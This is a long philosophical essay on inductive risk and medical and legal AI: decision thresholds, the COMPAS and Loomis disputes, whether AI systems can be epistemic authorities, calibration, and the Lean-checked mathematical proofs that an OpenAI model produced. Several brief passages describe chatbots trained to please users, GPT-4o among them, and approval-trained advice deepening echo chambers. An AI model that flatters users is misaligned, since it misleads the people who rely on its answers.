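Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the best-known argument about it is older. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argues that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

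*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes how toxicologists face this choice. They give a chemical to some rats, compare those rats' cancer rate with the rate in untreated rats, and count the difference as real only if it is statistically significant. A stricter standard of significance produces fewer false positives, in which a harmless chemical looks dangerous, but more false negatives, in which a dangerous one looks harmless. Toxicologists can reduce both only with a better experiment, and in the 1990s a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million. So they have to decide how much risk of needless regulation to accept to avoid harm to public health.

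Douglas does not think values count as evidence. Hoping that a chemical is safe gives a toxicologist no reason to believe that it is, but her values may properly affect how much evidence she asks for before she calls it safe.

### The threshold for acting

For a single yes-or-no decision, the argument leads to the threshold already described for labelling a mole malignant. If *F* is the harm of a false alarm and *M* the harm of a miss, each compared with making the right decision, removing a mole is better when its probability of cancer, *p*, satisfies

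*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A patient who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. One who thinks it is four times as bad has a threshold of 20%. If both have moles with a 15% risk, only the first should have the mole removed.

By the same formula, a cut-off of *t* is right for someone who thinks a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. Classification software often uses 50% by default, which is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. A clinic that sent patients for a biopsy only when their risk was above 70% would be treating a needless biopsy as more than twice as bad as a missed cancer.

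A patient who sees only the word "positive" can't tell which cut-off produced it. But if she knows the cut-off, she may be able to use the label even if her own threshold is different. Suppose the cut-off is a 10% risk and her threshold is 20%. She can accept every negative, because a risk below 10% is also below 20%. She has reason to question only the positives, because some of them will have a risk between 10% and 20%.

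If she can't find out the risk for her own mole, she should compare her threshold with the share of the system's positives that turn out to be cancer. If that share is 40%, she does best to have the mole removed, although she will sometimes have an operation she would have refused had she known the mole's own risk. So people don't always need to share a system's error priorities to defer to it. Disagreement matters when it would change the decision, and someone who knows whether the system is biased towards positive or negative answers can often still rely on one of the two.

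### Trusting people who weigh errors as one would

In *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, Irzik and Kurtulmus (2019) distinguish two kinds of well-founded trust in scientists. Basic trust requires the scientists to be honest and their research to be reliable. The listener must have good reasons to think so and must treat the scientists' word as a strong reason for belief. Enhanced trust, which is for questions that affect public welfare, also requires that the scientists weigh possible errors as the listener would and that she have reason to believe they do.

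They illustrate the difference with a lecturer whose two teaching assistants each report catching a student cheating. The lecturer trusts both assistants but particularly dreads accusing an innocent student. The first assistant shares this fear, while the second cares more about catching every cheat. The lecturer is therefore more inclined to act on the first assistant's report.

This seems right, but if both assistants reported that nobody had cheated, the lecturer should find the second one's report more convincing, because that assistant would have reported a fainter suspicion. Shared priorities make a source's accusations more useful to this lecturer, but not everything it reports.

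Torsten Wilholt, on whom Irzik and Kurtulmus build, holds the stricter view that a scientist who uses colleagues' results merely relies on those colleagues, rather than trusting them, unless they broadly agree on how to weigh errors. Irzik and Kurtulmus reply that depending on someone's honesty is already a form of trust. They add that errors about how stars form are unlikely to affect public welfare, so there may be no priorities to agree on. The public's priorities may also be mistaken, for instance because people disregard certain populations or long-term effects. Scientists would not become untrustworthy by rejecting such mistaken priorities.

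People's priorities can be mistaken, which is a good reason not to require agreement in every case. If users of a medical chatbot cared little about a side effect that mainly harmed other people's children, its developers would be right not to adopt their priorities. Irzik and Kurtulmus accordingly claim only that people can have enhanced trust if scientists have taken their priorities into account and those people have good reason to believe it.

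Laypeople cannot easily acquire that reason. A scientist's degrees and publications are evidence of reliable work, but not much evidence of which errors the scientist most wants to avoid. Irzik and Kurtulmus suggest "hybrid forums", in which scientists and a representative group of citizens spend days or weeks discussing an issue. The citizens can ask what would happen if the scientists were wrong, and the media can report any agreement to everyone else. Diversity among researchers is a weaker sign that they weigh errors as a layperson would, since their training may have given them all similar values.

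A hospital could hold such a forum before choosing a cut-off for its mole classifier. However, no single cut-off would suit both the patient with a 10% threshold and the one with a 20% threshold. Irzik and Kurtulmus acknowledge that enhanced trust is hard to maintain when members of the public disagree. They also use the British controversy over the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine to argue that enhanced trust may be hard to achieve when individual and collective interests diverge.

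### Fitting medical AI to the patient

One solution is to let the priorities vary between patients. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argues for "value-flexible" medical AI. Her example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, ranked cancer treatments by how long patients could expect to live free of disease. A terminally ill patient might prefer comfort to a few more months of chemotherapy, but the ranking did not take this preference into account. McDougall warns that such fixed and hidden values could return medicine to the days when doctors decided what was best for their patients.

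McDougall argues that a patient's values should shape the list of treatments from the start. One could reply that a ranking is only advice, so the patient can still choose the third treatment on the list. But her worry is plausible, because people tend to follow automated recommendations. Showing how often patients who see a ranked list choose differently from patients who first discuss their goals would take an experiment.

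For breast cancer screening, some researchers have proposed either giving clinicians the raw probability or combining it with the patient's answers to a questionnaire, modelled on the one financial advisers use to find out how much risk an investor will accept. Patients with no settled preference would get a default threshold, which somebody would still have to choose.

Finding out what patients want is also difficult. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, describe several methods, including the "standard gamble". A patient chooses between living with a health problem for certain and taking a gamble that would either restore normal health or kill her. The researcher varies the odds until the patient has no preference between the two options.

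Suppose she would accept at most a 1% risk of death to avoid the effects of an unnecessary operation, and at most a 9% risk to avoid the effects of a late cancer diagnosis. She treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 10%. If she would accept at most a 4% risk to avoid the effects of a late diagnosis, her threshold would be 20%, and she would no longer want a mole with a 15% risk removed. Few people could confidently say whether their answer was 4% or 9%, and Yu and colleagues note that answers can change with how a question is framed.

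A language model's priorities are easier to change than those of a system with a fixed cut-off. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 about growth hormone for a short 14-year-old boy with no diagnosed cause for his height, instructing it to take the viewpoint of his doctor, his insurance company or his parents. This flexibility helps the parents only if they know whose viewpoint the model is using. A hospital or insurer could set the viewpoint in instructions that patients never see.

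HealthManagement's *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* describes a proposed remedy called "Values In the Model". Testers would give a clinical AI system a set of cases whose answers depend on values, and a label would show whose choices the system's answers resembled. If a patient learned from the label, for example, that a system usually agreed with most insurers but not with most patients, she would still have to find out whether she agreed with most patients.

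### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known public dispute over which AI errors matter most concerned COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Northpointe (now Equivant) developed it, and some American courts have used it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In May 2016, Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of scores given to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They treated medium and high scores as "higher risk" and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years.

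| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure, because a higher-risk label meant about the same thing for both groups. Roughly six in ten people who received it reoffended, whether they were Black or white.

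Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why both sides could be right about the figures. Let the base rate be the share of a group who reoffend, precision the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend, and the miss rate the share of reoffenders labelled low risk. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk, is then

base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate).

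Suppose a tool has a miss rate of 0.35 and a precision of 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend, and the tool labels 325 of them high risk. Those 325 make up 60% of everyone it labels high risk, so it also labels about 217 of the 500 non-reoffenders high risk, a false positive rate of about 43%. In the second group, 400 people will reoffend. The tool labels 260 of them and about 173 of the 600 non-reoffenders high risk, a false positive rate of about 29%.

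A tool that raises any false alarms cannot have the same precision, miss rate and false positive rate in two groups with different base rates. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a similar result for risk scores. If the tool's precision stayed at 0.6, reducing the first group's false positive rate to 29% would mean missing 57% of its reoffenders instead of 35%.

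More data about who reoffended would not have settled which measure mattered more. Someone most troubled by harm to people who would not have reoffended has reason to look at the false positive rates, while someone who wants a label to mean the same for every defendant has reason to prefer equal precision. If each kind of mistake is equally harmful whoever the defendant is, the threshold formula gives a single cut-off, which will usually produce unequal false positive rates when base rates differ. Equalising those rates could require treating two defendants with the same risk differently because of their race.

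The base rates were also open to dispute, since new charges depend on whom the police arrest as well as on who commits crimes. COMPAS did not use race as an input, but Ross points out that a system can combine other facts, such as a person's postcode and university, in a way that amounts to a judgement based on race.

### A secret method at sentencing

In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS in *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the rating violated his right to due process because he couldn't challenge its accuracy while Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret.

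The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind his score and that the trial judge had other grounds for it. It also ruled that judges must not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports containing a score had to include warnings that the method was secret and that some studies had questioned whether such tools disproportionately rated minority offenders as higher risk. But they did not have to include the false positive rate or explain how Northpointe chose its cut-offs. A judge could therefore follow the warnings without knowing how many false alarms the developer was willing to accept for each reoffender correctly identified. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

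Since then, research has weakened the argument that courts must accept secrecy to get accuracy. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that a simple model using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. A 2019 Idaho law stops developers of pretrial risk tools from using trade secrecy to withhold how the tools work.

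Such disclosure is not yet the norm. In *AI Evidence and Due Process*, a retired judge's account of AI in American criminal cases, MacKenzie (2026) reports that courts have rarely defined what vendors must disclose, and that trade secrecy still prevents defendants from challenging these tools. MacKenzie thinks source code is the wrong thing to ask for, and that defendants instead need independent tests on people like them, error rates for different groups, the conditions for which the developer designed the tool, and the name of a qualified person who reviewed its output.

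In Loomis's case, disclosing error rates for different groups would have shown the pattern that ProPublica found without revealing Northpointe's formula. A defence lawyer could then have argued that the label produced too many false alarms, but the judge would still have had to decide how many were acceptable.

### Reporting a probability instead

Much of this problem would disappear if systems reported probabilities and left the threshold to the people affected. The patients with thresholds of 10% and 20% could both accept an estimated risk of 15% and make different decisions. They would defer to the system about the facts while keeping their own view of which mistake was worse.

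Rudner rejected a similar proposal for scientists. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability *p* has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*, and so must have decided that the evidence for *p* was strong enough. This doesn't seem to follow, because one can be 15% confident of something without first accepting a claim about one's confidence. A classifier's developers must decide that its probabilities are accurate enough to publish. But if their tests show that a reported 15% really means between 13% and 17%, the remaining uncertainty would not change either patient's decision.

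Douglas raises a more serious difficulty. She argues that scientists run risks of error before their work is applied, and that the people who apply it never see those risks. She is replying to the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, who thought that those people should weigh the consequences of error.

Her example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Pathologists later re-examined the same slides of rat liver twice and came to different conclusions about how many contained tumours. For the last review, in 1990, the paper industry commissioned seven pathologists, who disagreed enough that they settled the classifications by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their review. Calling every borderline slide harmless risks underestimating the danger to the public, while calling them all cancerous risks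 needless regulation. Hiding from the pathologists which rats had received the chemical would not have fully removed the problem, because they could have recognised the rats on the higher doses by signs of liver poisoning.

Doctors who label photographs for a mole classifier may face the same choice. Suppose that of 100 similar moles, 8 are clearly cancerous and 15 are borderline. A well-trained classifier will estimate the risk at 8% if the doctors label the borderline moles benign, and at 23% if they label them malignant. Patients with removal thresholds of 10% and 20% would both keep the mole in the first case and have it removed in the second. The doctors' view of which errors matter most would then decide whether the mole is removed, even though each patient had set her own threshold.

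The choice of what to predict can have a similar effect, as it did when a hospital algorithm predicted costs instead of illness. So a user who is given a probability can apply her own priorities to the final decision, but she also needs to know how the developers defined the outcome and handled unclear cases. A regulator or hospital committee could check this for her.

Translating probabilities into words introduces another choice. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele (2012) agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. For instance, an adviser who must call an outcome either "likely" or "very likely" has to decide which word would be worse to use mistakenly.

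Chatbots mostly answer in words too. If a patient describes her mole, a chatbot might reply that it is probably harmless but worth having checked. She can't compare that answer with a threshold of 10% or 20%. She could ask for a number, but she would need evidence that the model's numbers were accurate for questions like hers. In a 2023 technical report, OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely after the first stage of training, but less closely after the later training that turned it into an assistant. Newer models may do better, but she would still need results for the one she was using.

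A chatbot's answer also leaves possibilities out. Many conditions can cause a headache, and no useful answer lists them all. Suppose an answer omits a dangerous cause that has a 1% probability. A user who thinks missing it would be 200 times as bad as having an unnecessary test would want the test, because her threshold for testing is about 0.5%. But she can't apply that threshold to a possibility she has never heard of. She could ask the chatbot to include every dangerous cause above 0.5%, but she would then depend on it to judge which causes were dangerous and how likely they were.

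## The view that AI systems are instruments and not authorities

Some philosophers think that someone who asks a chatbot which causes of a headache are dangerous is mistaking an instrument for an adviser. On their view, people owe deference, if they owe it to anyone, to those who understand what they say and can answer for it. They hold that AI systems can do neither, so a dermatologist may use a mole classifier only as she would use a calibrated gauge, relying on her own training to judge how far to trust the reading.

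People also believe gauges without checking them. A nurse who reads 39.4°C on a thermometer believes the patient has a fever and makes no estimate of her own. Defenders of the instrument view can accept this, but they deny that the thermometer is an authority. They would say that if the nurse is deferring to anyone, it is to the people who made and tested it.

### Accuracy without understanding

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject the argument, made by some writers, that doctors have an obligation to defer to an AI system that outperforms them at a task such as diagnosis. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the intellectual abilities of the person who has it, and argue that expertise requires understanding. As Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) summarise this view in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, someone who understands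 can recognise that a claim is true, appreciate why its truth matters, and act on it. A classifier that labels a photograph "malignant" does none of these things, and it might return the same label for a mole painted on a doll.

Ferrario and colleagues still think an AI system can contribute to expertise. They use the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread across people and their tools. If a person successfully appropriates an AI system, the two together form a "hybrid" agent that can be both an expert and an authority. Any duty to defer is then owed to the pair. For example, a patient might have a duty to defer to a dermatologist who uses a classifier well, but not to the classifier alone.

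This fits how people think about an astronomer and her telescope. But the argument from understanding doesn't rule out that accuracy can create a duty to rely on a machine. A smoke alarm understands nothing, yet a hotel manager who ignored it because he couldn't smell smoke would be acting wrongly. His duty comes from what the alarm indicates and what is at stake for his guests. A dermatologist could have a similar duty to act on a classifier's label if she had good evidence that the classifier was more accurate than she was.

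### Medicine as the authority

Kerasidou and Kerasidou reach a similar conclusion by asking what knowledge we can attribute to medical AI. They build on Dylan Mirek Popowicz's *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, which locates a doctor's authority in the practice of medicine. Popowicz describes authorities as people who give access to a practice to people who lack the expertise to use it themselves. For example, a dermatologist can explain to her patient what would count as a good reason to remove a mole, and how to find out whether there is one.

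Kerasidou and Kerasidou then argue that AI uses a different method from medicine. Medicine forms and tests hypotheses and seeks causes, while machine learning looks for correlations in large amounts of data, and its results may not apply outside the setting that produced them. They conclude that as long as medicine aims to explain why something is so, medical AI should be subject to the authority of medical practice, as one of doctors' tools.

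They also answer London's point that doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing how the drugs work. They reply that medicine has gaps in its knowledge of causes but tries to close them with methods such as randomised trials. Accepting a result merely because it works would let practical reasons replace epistemic ones.

This reply is less convincing than it looks, because a randomised trial can show that a drug helps patients recover without showing how it works. Kerasidou and Kerasidou themselves note that evidence-based medicine, the main approach in Western medicine today, ranks trials at the top of its hierarchy of evidence and reasoning about mechanisms at the bottom. Researchers could run such a trial on a classifier by assigning some clinics to use it and others not to, then counting the late-stage melanomas in each group. If the clinics using it had fewer, the classifier would have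 passed medicine's own test of whether using it helps patients, even though it works by correlation. Much ordinary diagnosis also works by correlation. For example, doctors treat a ragged border as a sign that a mole may be cancerous, although the border doesn't cause the cancer.

The argument is stronger when AI systems are used to choose treatments. One network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The correlation was real, but a hospital needed to know its cause before sending such patients home.

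Clinical practice may already be moving beyond using AI as a gauge that a doctor reads. Kerasidou and Kerasidou mention that NICE, which issues guidance on treatments and technologies for England's health service, recently approved a skin cancer detection system that clinics can also use autonomously. If they do, no dermatologist judges each reading. Competent people can still decide which patients the system may assess and when to switch it off, much as engineers set a thermostat's limits and then leave it alone. Most defenders of the instrument view seem to have closer supervision in mind.

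### Mizrahi's two arguments

Language models look less like gauges than mole classifiers do, because they answer in sentences. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, gives two arguments against treating them as authorities:

1. If language models are bullshit machines, they are not authorities worthy of epistemic respect.
2. If they cannot take responsibility for their outputs and be held accountable for them, they are not such authorities either.

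"Bullshit" is a technical term here, which most people in this debate take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He used it for speech made without regard for whether it is true. Mizrahi thinks the outputs of a bullshit machine can't reliably indicate the truth. The philosopher Rico Hauswald, whose work Mizrahi criticises, replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asking in his title why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines.

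A thermometer is indifferent to the truth, but it is reliable because of how it was built. Indifference is a bad sign in a human speaker because he probably has some other aim, such as impressing his listeners. The same worry applies to a chatbot to the extent that its training rewarded answers for pleasing people, as GPT-4o's did. But this worry concerns one way of training models, and researchers can measure how much that training harms accuracy. Wyatt's *Output first* similarly proposes an account of bullshit in language models that focuses on the quality of their outputs.

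The argument from responsibility doesn't depend on how often a model is right. A doctor who gives careless advice can lose her patients' trust and her licence, so she has a reason to be careful and they have some assurance that she will be. A language model has no licence to lose, so its users lack this source of assurance. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) draw the stronger conclusion that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

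That seems too strong. Suppose a hiker finds a weather station whose owner went bankrupt last month, and its display shows a temperature of −15°C. Nobody is responsible for the display any more, but she still has a reason to put on her gloves. Responsibility matters to what she should believe mainly because responsible owners repair their equipment. After five years without an owner, the display would be much less reliable. Responsibility also matters to legal questions that have little to do with belief, such as who must compensate her if she gets frostbite.

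### Widening the concept of authority

Hauswald thinks the concept of an authority should change so that AI systems can qualify. On the standard view, as Mizrahi reports Hauswald's argument, an authority knows or understands more than a novice, and language models arguably know nothing because they have no beliefs. Yet people's relationships with language models resemble novices' relationships with experts in several ways. Changing the concept would resolve this conflict without denying that the models are authorities or granting them beliefs.

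On his account, a person defers to a language model when she treats its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough for her to adopt the beliefs they suggest. The outputs are suitable for deference if they are reliably related to the truth. Neither condition requires the model to have beliefs.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this makes a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age, which Bell finds unacceptable because it reduces authority to reliability. But a person can have good reason to replace her own opinion with a source's answer whether or not the source is an authority. A forester who guesses that a tree is 60 years old, and then counts 84 rings in its stump, should drop his guess entirely rather than average the two numbers. He doesn't need to think of the stump as an authority to do this.

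Other writers have tried to find a middle position. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, discuss "quasi-testimony", a concept under which devices can assert things in some conditions without being equivalent to people. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that a system might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Defending the comparison with experts against Boisseau's criticism, they say the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, which doesn't require AI to be an expert.

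### Reasoning as if the system were a witness

Bell doubts that new definitions help much. If philosophers agreed to call two rival chatbots authorities, a user would still not know which one to believe. Bell suggests keeping the ordinary concepts and using a human testifier, someone who tells others things, only as a model for the AI. A physicist can model a gas as a collection of billiard balls without believing that molecules are balls, and a philosopher can likewise ask what a patient should do if the chatbot were a doctor.

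Bell adapts conditions from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse to decide when a conclusion about people carries over to AI:

- The AI must resemble the human testifier in some observable respects.
- In the human case, the conclusion must depend on those respects.
- There must be no known difference that would break the connection in the case of the AI.

A layperson choosing between two human experts, for example, can look at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them, because these bear on which expert is likely to be right. AI systems have track records and biases too, and their lack of beliefs doesn't seem to make those less informative, so the advice applies to them too. Bell says the method works less well for questions that depend on how a system is built, such as how training with human feedback affects whether people should believe its outputs.

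Bell also reads Ross's tests for relying on opaque AI as an example of the method, since Ross adapted them from Hardwig's conditions for relying on experts. In this case, the last condition is harder to meet than Bell allows. Bell likens the opacity of an algorithm to that of an expert's reasoning, but an expert's colleagues can usually examine her reasons, whereas nobody may be able to examine how an opaque network reaches its outputs.

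### Duede's argument that deep learning fits neither category

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. But the justification can't be the same as for trusting experts. A physicist who can't follow a theorem's proof may still accept the theorem, but only because mathematicians have examined the proof. Duede argues that nobody can examine a neural network's reasons for its outputs, even if it has them.

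Duede also argues that scientists cannot trust a network as they trust an instrument. Some instruments work because a physical process connects them to what they measure. When radiation passes through the gas in a Geiger counter, it frees an electron, which frees others, until there is enough charge to detect. Users don't have to understand the process to rely on it. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody then knew how the lenses magnified. A camera similarly connects a mole to a classifier, but no law of nature connects a pattern of pixels to the label "malignant".

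Other instruments, such as computer simulations, work because they carry out a sound procedure. To rely on a simulation, scientists need to know which principles it applies and when those principles hold. Anyone with access to a neural network can write it out as one enormous formula, but they generally can't say what principles the formula expresses.

Duede also denies that a good test score is enough. Networks with the same score can behave very differently in use, and real data may contain so many unusual cases that a test misses important ones. The worry about unusual cases seems overstated if the score is the share of correct answers. Suppose a classifier was right about 90% of 2,000 randomly chosen photographs. Its accuracy on further photographs from the same source is probably within about 1.3 percentage points of 90%, however strange some of them are, because strange photographs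 turn up in the sample too. But the score doesn't show which strange photographs the classifier gets wrong, and it may be a poor guide to the classifier's accuracy on photographs from another source.

Duede concludes that deep learning needs a new kind of justification, in which scientists observe the network itself and experiment on it. Defenders of computational reliabilism might reply that their indicators of reliability already cover this. Galileo also experimented on his telescopes, and Duede acknowledges that scientists calibrate some physical instruments by experiment. The important difference between these instruments and a network is how far a test result extends to untested cases.

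### What calibration involves

To calibrate an instrument, someone gives it inputs whose true values are known from an independent reference, records the error, and states the range over which the correction holds. Suppose a mercury thermometer reads 1° in melting ice and 103° in water boiling at sea level. The true values are 0° and 100°, so

true temperature = (reading − 1) × 100 / 102,

and a reading of 52° means 50°. Two tests cover all the temperatures in between because mercury expands almost evenly. They don't cover −50°, because mercury freezes at about −39°.

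A mole classifier can meet part of this description. Testers can give it photographs of moles that pathologists have examined, so the inputs are known and the reference is independent. If the reference is instead the opinion of the dermatologists who labelled the training photographs, it isn't independent, and the test will miss any mistakes the classifier shares with them.

The range is harder to state. A thermometer responds mainly to one quantity, while a classifier may respond to many. If only ten yes-or-no features of a photograph affected its accuracy, and they could interact in any way, testers would have to check 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. At 100 photographs per combination, they would need 102,400 photographs, and they would first have to know which ten features mattered.

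"Calibrated" has another meaning in statistics that can make a system look more like a gauge than it is. A classifier is calibrated in this sense if, for instance, 12% of the moles it gives a 12% risk are cancerous. If 12% of all moles in a clinic are cancerous, a program that gave every mole a 12% risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which moles are more likely to be cancerous.

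Language models fit the comparison with instruments less well. They can be tested on many questions with known answers, but their score doesn't reliably predict how they will do on the next question. For example, Gemma usually misread a short program until researchers renamed two of the program's inputs. This is like a thermometer whose error depends on the colour of the wall behind it. A company can also replace the model behind a chatbot, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, and users would then need to calibrate it again.

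A language model can still serve as an instrument if its job is narrow enough. A hospital could use one to sort pathology reports by whether they record a melanoma. It could fix the model's version and instructions, compare the model's answers on 2,000 reports with those of two pathologists who hadn't seen the model's answers, and use it only on reports from the same laboratory. That would be close to calibration. A patient who asks the same model about her headache is using it outside the range the hospital tested.

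### An agreed reference

If AI systems are instruments, the people who rely on them don't need to reason the way the systems do. A nurse and a thermometer's manufacturer have to mean the same thing by 39.4°C, but the nurse doesn't need to know why mercury expands. With a classifier that checks moles for cancer, the patient and the testers could agree to judge its accuracy against biopsy results. A specialist who counts a growth as malignant only if it would have spread would need a different standard, and might find the same classifier much less accurate.

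Agreeing on a reference for correctness does not settle which errors are most important to avoid. If a device signals a fever only by lighting a red lamp, a nurse also needs to know the temperature at which the lamp comes on, because that threshold affects the balance between missed fevers and false alarms.

Some questions have no agreed answers against which to check an AI system. If a patient asks a chatbot whether to tell her employer about her illness, nobody can supply similar cases with answers that everyone accepts as correct. On the instrument view, the chatbot's reply therefore doesn't measure anything. She may still find it useful, as she might a stranger's suggestion, but she would have to judge for herself whether it was good advice.

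## Whether correctness can be checked without following the reasoning

Someone can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works if somebody has compared its readings with known temperatures. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) describes how laypeople can sometimes test a human expert in a similar way. Most of an astronomer's claims are "esoteric" to a layperson, who can't tell whether they are true. But if the astronomer predicts a solar eclipse at a particular place and time, anyone there can check by looking up. The claim then becomes "exoteric", and the layperson gains evidence about the astronomer's reliability without following any of her calculations.

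The astronomer's eclipse prediction is good evidence because a guess would almost never be right. How far it supports her other claims depends on how she made it. A person who can predict eclipses probably knows a lot about orbits, but a chatbot may have picked up the date from an almanac in its training text. In that case, a correct answer shows that the chatbot is a good source of eclipse dates, but is little evidence that it could work out the orbit of a newly discovered comet.

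Outsiders can test an astronomer's expertise by seeing whether a predicted eclipse happens, but some subjects have no such test. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a subject of this kind a cognitive island if it also has no link to another subject that does have a test. On an island, it takes an expert to recognise an expert. Morality and art are plausible examples. Nguyen thinks some people can still find good advice on an island, but warns of a "runaway echo chamber", in which someone with poor judgement picks a bad adviser, learns worse judgement from that adviser and then picks even worse ones. A chatbot trained partly on its users' approval might make this more likely, because users with poor judgement would reward the advice they already liked.

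Scientists can get stuck in a similar circle. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, but most of the physicists who built their own detectors found nothing. To know whether a detector worked, they needed to know whether there were waves to find, but finding that out required a working detector. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the experimenter's regress. *Golem.AI*, an essay that applies the idea to AI, explains that scientists escape the regress partly through debate and provisional agreement about what counts as a valid result. They can also test a detector with an artificial pulse of known size, though this helps only if the pulse resembles what they are looking for.

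For AI outputs, the way out of the circle is sometimes easy and sometimes missing altogether. It is easiest in mathematics.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check it. Somebody first writes the theorem in Lean and defines every term in it. A person or an AI system then supplies a proof, which Lean breaks into elementary steps. Regardless of who or what wrote the proof, a small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, accepts it only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Authors can leave a gap by typing "sorry", or add axioms of their own, but a reader can have Lean list any such shortcuts.

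On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

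OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 more to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

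Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this is not the model's error rate, because mathematicians had hardly begun reading the manuscripts. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the formalised share at about 42%. It quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. This would help readers judge the unformalised manuscripts, because a convincing manuscript without a Lean check would be much weaker evidence if the model also wrote convincing but false proofs for many of those problems.

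With a Lean check, people can be confident in a result that nobody understands. One of the manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years working towards a proof, said the new proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, wrote about it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) the day after the release. He was "pretty sure" that the proof was correct and pointed to its Lean certificate, although people appeared to understand almost none of the new proofs yet.

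Aaronson's confidence seems reasonable, which counts against the view that somebody must be able to follow a system's reasoning before anyone relies on the result. His example is stronger than AlphaZero, because at least some grandmasters could study AlphaZero's moves before long. But it also partly supports defenders of shared reasoning, because checking a theorem means checking that every step follows by rules that mathematicians accept. Mathematicians don't need to share whatever process the model used to find those steps.

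### Agreeing on what the theorem says

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the theorem people had in mind. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that her program sorts lists of numbers, and writes in Lean only that its output is always in ascending order. She has forgotten to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, so Lean would accept a proof of her statement even for a program that always returns an empty list.

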